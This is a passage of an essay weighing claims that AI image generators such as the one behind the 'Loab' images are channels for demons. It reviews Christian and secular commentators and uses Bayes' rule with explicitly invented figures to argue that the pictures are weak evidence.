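In "Demonic", a 2022 essay for his publication Pirate Wires, Mike Solana described meeting "an A.I.-generated demonic entity" on Twitter, printed "REDACTED" in place of Loab's name, and asked why Swanson had picked a name associated with demonology. Swanson took the name from garbled lettering in one of the first four portraits, and Solana does not say which demon he had in mind. He also asked whether Swanson and everyone who shared the thread had created an egregore, an occult term for a being that people bring into existence by thinking about it together. But he wrote that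 he did not mean "to imply A.I. has opened a literal gateway to Hell", and most of the essay is about what image generators will do to artists.

The media scholar Shira Chess, in *A Demon in a Box?*, also calls Loab an egregore, by which she means a product of the many images of monstrous women in our culture. This explanation doesn't require a spirit. Chess answers the question of whether there is a demon in AI with "Honestly, I don't know."

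The boldest version comes from a conversation between Michael Knowles, a Catholic host at the conservative media company The Daily Wire, and Fr. Dan Reehil, an exorcist. According to Crisis Magazine's *Unholy Ghost in the Machine?* (2023), Knowles told Reehil about a "feminine demon called Loab" who kept appearing to users across the globe, "saying egregious things and producing indescribably heinous images". Almost all of this is wrong. The known pictures come from one artist's experiments, and most of those started from earlier pictures of her. Loab is a figure in still images, so she has never said anything, and the generator produced the images. The wording is the magazine's paraphrase, so some of the mistakes may not be Knowles's.

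Women of Grace's *What if Artificial Intelligence Becomes Evil?* later repeated the description but attributed it to Reehil, which gave the story an exorcist's authority. According to Crisis Magazine, Reehil's own contribution was a TikTok video about a chatbot and the son of Satan, which sounds like the story Dreher looked into.

Knowles was more careful on his own show that week, when he discussed a woman who said her chatbot had confessed, within eleven messages, to cheating on her. In the transcript in Media Matters' *Daily Wire host warns "evil spirits can use" AI* (2023), he denied that AI is the devil but said that "evil spirits can use these things". He argued that evil behaves like a person looking for a weak spot, and that the chatbot had targeted hers.

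### Kingsnorth and the force behind the screens

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who lives in Ireland and converted to Orthodox Christianity after practising Wicca, has made a much broader case. In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, he asked what force lies behind the internet, and whether talk of demons might be more than a metaphor. He starts from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who thought that every tool extends some human ability and that electronic technology would eventually simulate consciousness. He then notes that people who build or promote AI often talk about it in religious terms. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, answered "Not yet" to the question of whether God exists.

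Kingsnorth then discusses a 1986 paper in which the computer scientist David Black proposed that computers would become a body for Ahriman, whom the mystic Rudolf Steiner described as a spirit of cold calculation. Kingsnorth does not accept Steiner's theology, but he keeps the image of computers as a body. He suggests that connected machines are "a body whose mind is in the process of developing".

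Kingsnorth relies heavily on the word "usher." The journalist Ezra Klein had written that many AI developers feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world, and Kingsnorth asks who exactly is being ushered in. But Klein chose the word when summarizing what developers had told him, so it is weak evidence of what they believe, let alone of who might be coming.

In *Book Review*, Tyson interprets Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) as also saying that our inability to see how language models work gives demonic intelligences an opening. But our ignorance leaves as much room for every other explanation as it does for a spirit.

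Kingsnorth's essay does not mention Loab. Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, cited Loab in Mere Orthodoxy to support Kingsnorth, along with a New York Times reporter's unnerving conversation with a Microsoft chatbot. Shutt grants that such experiences do not suggest dark powers by themselves, but he thinks they do when taken together with the Bible. In his reading, the Bible places demonic forces behind human attempts, from Babel onwards, to build a kingdom without God.

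In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, Sayers (2025) asked Kingsnorth whether he really meant an external force. Kingsnorth said that as a Christian he believed in such forces, but he called his view of AI "an intuition" and said he was not trying to prove anything. He proposed waiting five years to see whether AI turns out to be a bubble or takes us into uncharted territory. Waiting would not settle whether demons are involved, because plenty of engineers who don't believe in demons also expect uncharted territory. Charles Carman reviewed Kingsnorth's book sympathetically in *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* (The New Atlantis), but found some of its grand claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect".

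### A spirit working through the machine

The strongest defence of the demonic interpretation is compatible with everything the engineers say. Shutt allows that AI may be simply a tool, but says a spirit could be using it. Someone who thinks a demon moves the pointer on a Ouija board can still accept that the pointer is a piece of plastic. The programme notes for Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* likewise call the whole internet "a giant Ouija board".

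Anthony Costello, writing for Patheos, collects passages from early Christian writers who regarded idols as dead wood and stone but still believed that demons used them. One of them, Minucius Felix, thought that demons lurked under statues, steered the flight of birds and directed the casting of lots. The random noise from which an image generator starts each picture is comparable to a cast lot. If a spirit chose the noise, every later step could still run as a textbook describes, and an engineer who checked those steps would find nothing wrong.

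A demon might not need to touch the computer at all. As the Substack writer culturedopinion, in *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, explains, Thomas Aquinas held that angels and demons can reach people either by moving matter or by working on the imagination. In the second case the pictures could be wholly ordinary and the demon's work would lie in what a viewer made of them. (The writer doubts that we live amid constant demonic attack, and uses possession mainly as a model of what technology does to our attention.)

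The defence also has difficulties, some of them internal to Christianity. The thesis *A New Metaphysics for Christian Demonology* asks how an immaterial demon could affect a material world. Human souls have bodies, God is omnipotent, and angels receive God's help, but demons apparently have none of these advantages. In *The Artificial Intelligence Demon*, Fr. Mike Driscoll (2026) sees no such problem and assumes that demons have an inherent power to move objects and interfere with physical processes, including electricity.

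Kennedy Hall argues in Crisis Magazine that a demon could attach itself to the machines that run an AI system, because computers are physical objects and a curse can attach a demon to an object. But the Catholic source he quotes says that this happens with the permission of whoever has rights over the object, and Hall does not suggest who gave permission for the machines.

A technical explanation of how a picture came about does not rule out a demonic one, because someone who believes that spirits act through mechanisms can accept the whole technical account.

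### What the pictures can prove

Compatibility is a low bar, though. A spirit who works through ordinary processes and leaves no trace is just as compatible with a picture of a lighthouse. Loab is evidence for a demon only if such a figure was likelier to turn up with demons at work than without them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

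new belief = (prior × chance with demons) ÷ [(prior × chance with demons) + ((1 − prior) × chance without demons)]

In an invented example, someone is 10% confident that demons act through image generators. They think a figure like Loab had a 95% chance of turning up if demons do, and a 90% chance if demons don't. By Bayes' rule, Loab's appearance raises their confidence only to about 10.5%, which is (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they had put the chance without demons at 1%, their confidence would have risen to about 91%.

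So the argument depends on how surprising Loab is if no demon was involved, and that depends on which event needs explaining. The chance that Swanson's prompt would return this particular woman, with triangular red patches on her cheeks, may have been tiny, but it was presumably also tiny if a demon was involved, since no doctrine about demons predicts the patches. The event to explain is that somebody, somewhere, found a frightening figure who kept reappearing and told the internet about her.

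People made millions of pictures in 2022. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one experiment in a million produces something as eerie as Loab. The chance of at least one such result in 2.3 million independent experiments is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,300,000, or about 90%. This is not an estimate of the real chance, because experiments as odd as Swanson's were rarer than ordinary prompts, but the calculation shows that an event can be very unlikely in any one session and still be likely overall.

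Frightening pictures are also far more likely to reach the public than dull ones, which give nobody a reason to write a thread. Hannah Tu points out in Christ Over All that Swanson could easily have deleted the images and tried another prompt. Instead, Swanson kept them and invited readers to come back for their "daily Loab sighting". Such sharing makes it more likely that we would hear about a figure like Loab even if no demon were involved.

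It is also unsurprising that people called Loab a demon. Priegnitz reproduces an 1889 illustration, *The Unrestrained Demon*, which shows death as a spider in a web of power lines, and recalls that Allied airmen in the Second World War blamed gremlins for glitches in new equipment. In OSV News, a researcher named Ugolini similarly describes occultists who treat what a computer scientist would call a chatbot error as "the moment the demon speaks". But Priegnitz overstates his case when he writes that we "know" Loab is not cursed or haunted, because his evidence is that nobody has blamed her for any misfortune, except perhaps a bad dream.

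The 95% is also open to dispute. According to First Things, the Church Fathers thought that demons normally worked subtly, on people's attention and hidden vices, rather than through "visible horrors". On that view, a demon might well avoid anything as alarming as Loab. If the chance with demons were 80% instead of 95%, seeing her would lower the same person's confidence from 10% to about 9%.

Better evidence would be something that is hard to explain without a spirit. Exorcists tell stories of this kind. Reehil told Knowles about possessed people who spoke ancient languages and a woman who climbed a wall like a lizard. Nothing comparable happens in the Loab pictures. The evidence would have been stronger if Loab had started to appear to strangers who were using unrelated generators and had never seen her picture, although researchers would first have had to check for shared training data.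 Crisis Magazine's phrase "users across the globe" wrongly implies that more or less this happened, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The starting figure of 10% also needs to be justified. *Exorcism and Justified Belief in Demons* (2020) argues that exorcists, and others who have witnessed possessions, can be justified in believing that demons exist. Such a person might be nearly certain that demons exist before seeing any picture. But the belief at issue here is narrower, because someone can be sure that demons exist and still doubt that they have anything to do with image generators. Driscoll thinks it "extremely rare" to see harm that only a demon could explain, and sees no reason why God would give demons more freedom because people had invented AI. A believer who agreed with him might start far below 10%.

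Some people can go on believing that an object is haunted whatever they learn about it. Chess describes a wine cabinet that Kevin Mannis listed on eBay in 2003 with a warning that it contained a dybbuk, a malicious spirit from Jewish folklore. In 2021 Mannis admitted that he had made the story up, but owners still insisted that the cabinet was cursed, and some people suggested that he had cursed it himself. If Swanson confessed to a hoax, someone could likewise reply that a demon had inspired it. But a person who would believe in the demon whatever the evidence showed cannot also treat the pictures as evidence for it.

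### Does it matter whether a demon is there?

Several Christian writers think the more pressing danger lies in the people looking at the screen. For Tu, Loab reflects "the dark side of humanity" because the generator built her from things humans had made and because humans then embraced her. She quotes Swanson's remark that there was "something moving" about the grotesque scenes. Following the apologist Francis Schaeffer, Tu holds that Christian art should include sin and despair as a minor theme, with hope as the major one. She finds only the minor theme in Loab. This is a fair account of why the pictures spread, but it explains less about why the generator made them, since Swanson was not looking for gore when the first scenes appeared.

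An article in First Things takes its argument from Augustine. In his account, the signs that ancient diviners read in animal entrails and the flight of birds meant nothing, but the diviners' vices led them to see a revelation, and demons encouraged the mistake. The article argues that a chatbot user who hears a spirit in a program's predictions misuses attention in the same way, even if no demon is present. An article in Seen & Unseen similarly denies that chatbot illusions are necessarily demonic in themselves, and asks whether they point people towards the truth or trap them in deception.

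In his Church Times column, Brown wonders whether it makes sense to ask if the demons are real. He thinks the question could still be useful, because people who already believe in spirits would remember that some are "malevolent deceivers" and be more careful with a machine that flatters them. That may be so, but a useful belief can be false, and this one has a drawback. Reehil himself warned Knowles that an anxious obsession with demons would be a win for the demons.

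As far as anyone knows, Dreher has not used Loab as evidence, so the weakness of that evidence doesn't count against him. He claims that AI could literally be a channel for real demons. The puzzle about how a demon would move matter and Driscoll's point about rarity both bear on this claim, but neither shows that it is impossible, and Driscoll explicitly concedes that it is possible. The test that compares the chances of an output with and without demons would apply if Dreher offered a machine's output as a sign of a demon. His story of the boy and the chatbot comes closest to this, but the chatbot's output also looks likely without demons, since the program was designed to play characters.

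None of these objections refutes Dreher's weaker claim that people will come to treat AI as a kind of god or demon even if no spirit is involved. First Things comes close to endorsing it. Brown thinks it inevitable that we will feel we are dealing with "some kind of disembodied intelligence", because evolution has primed us to look for purpose in whatever we interact with. The claim depends on how people will behave, though, and Driscoll's worries suggest a different outcome. He expects adults to mistake AI for a friend, as a small child does with a stuffed doll, which falls short of worship.
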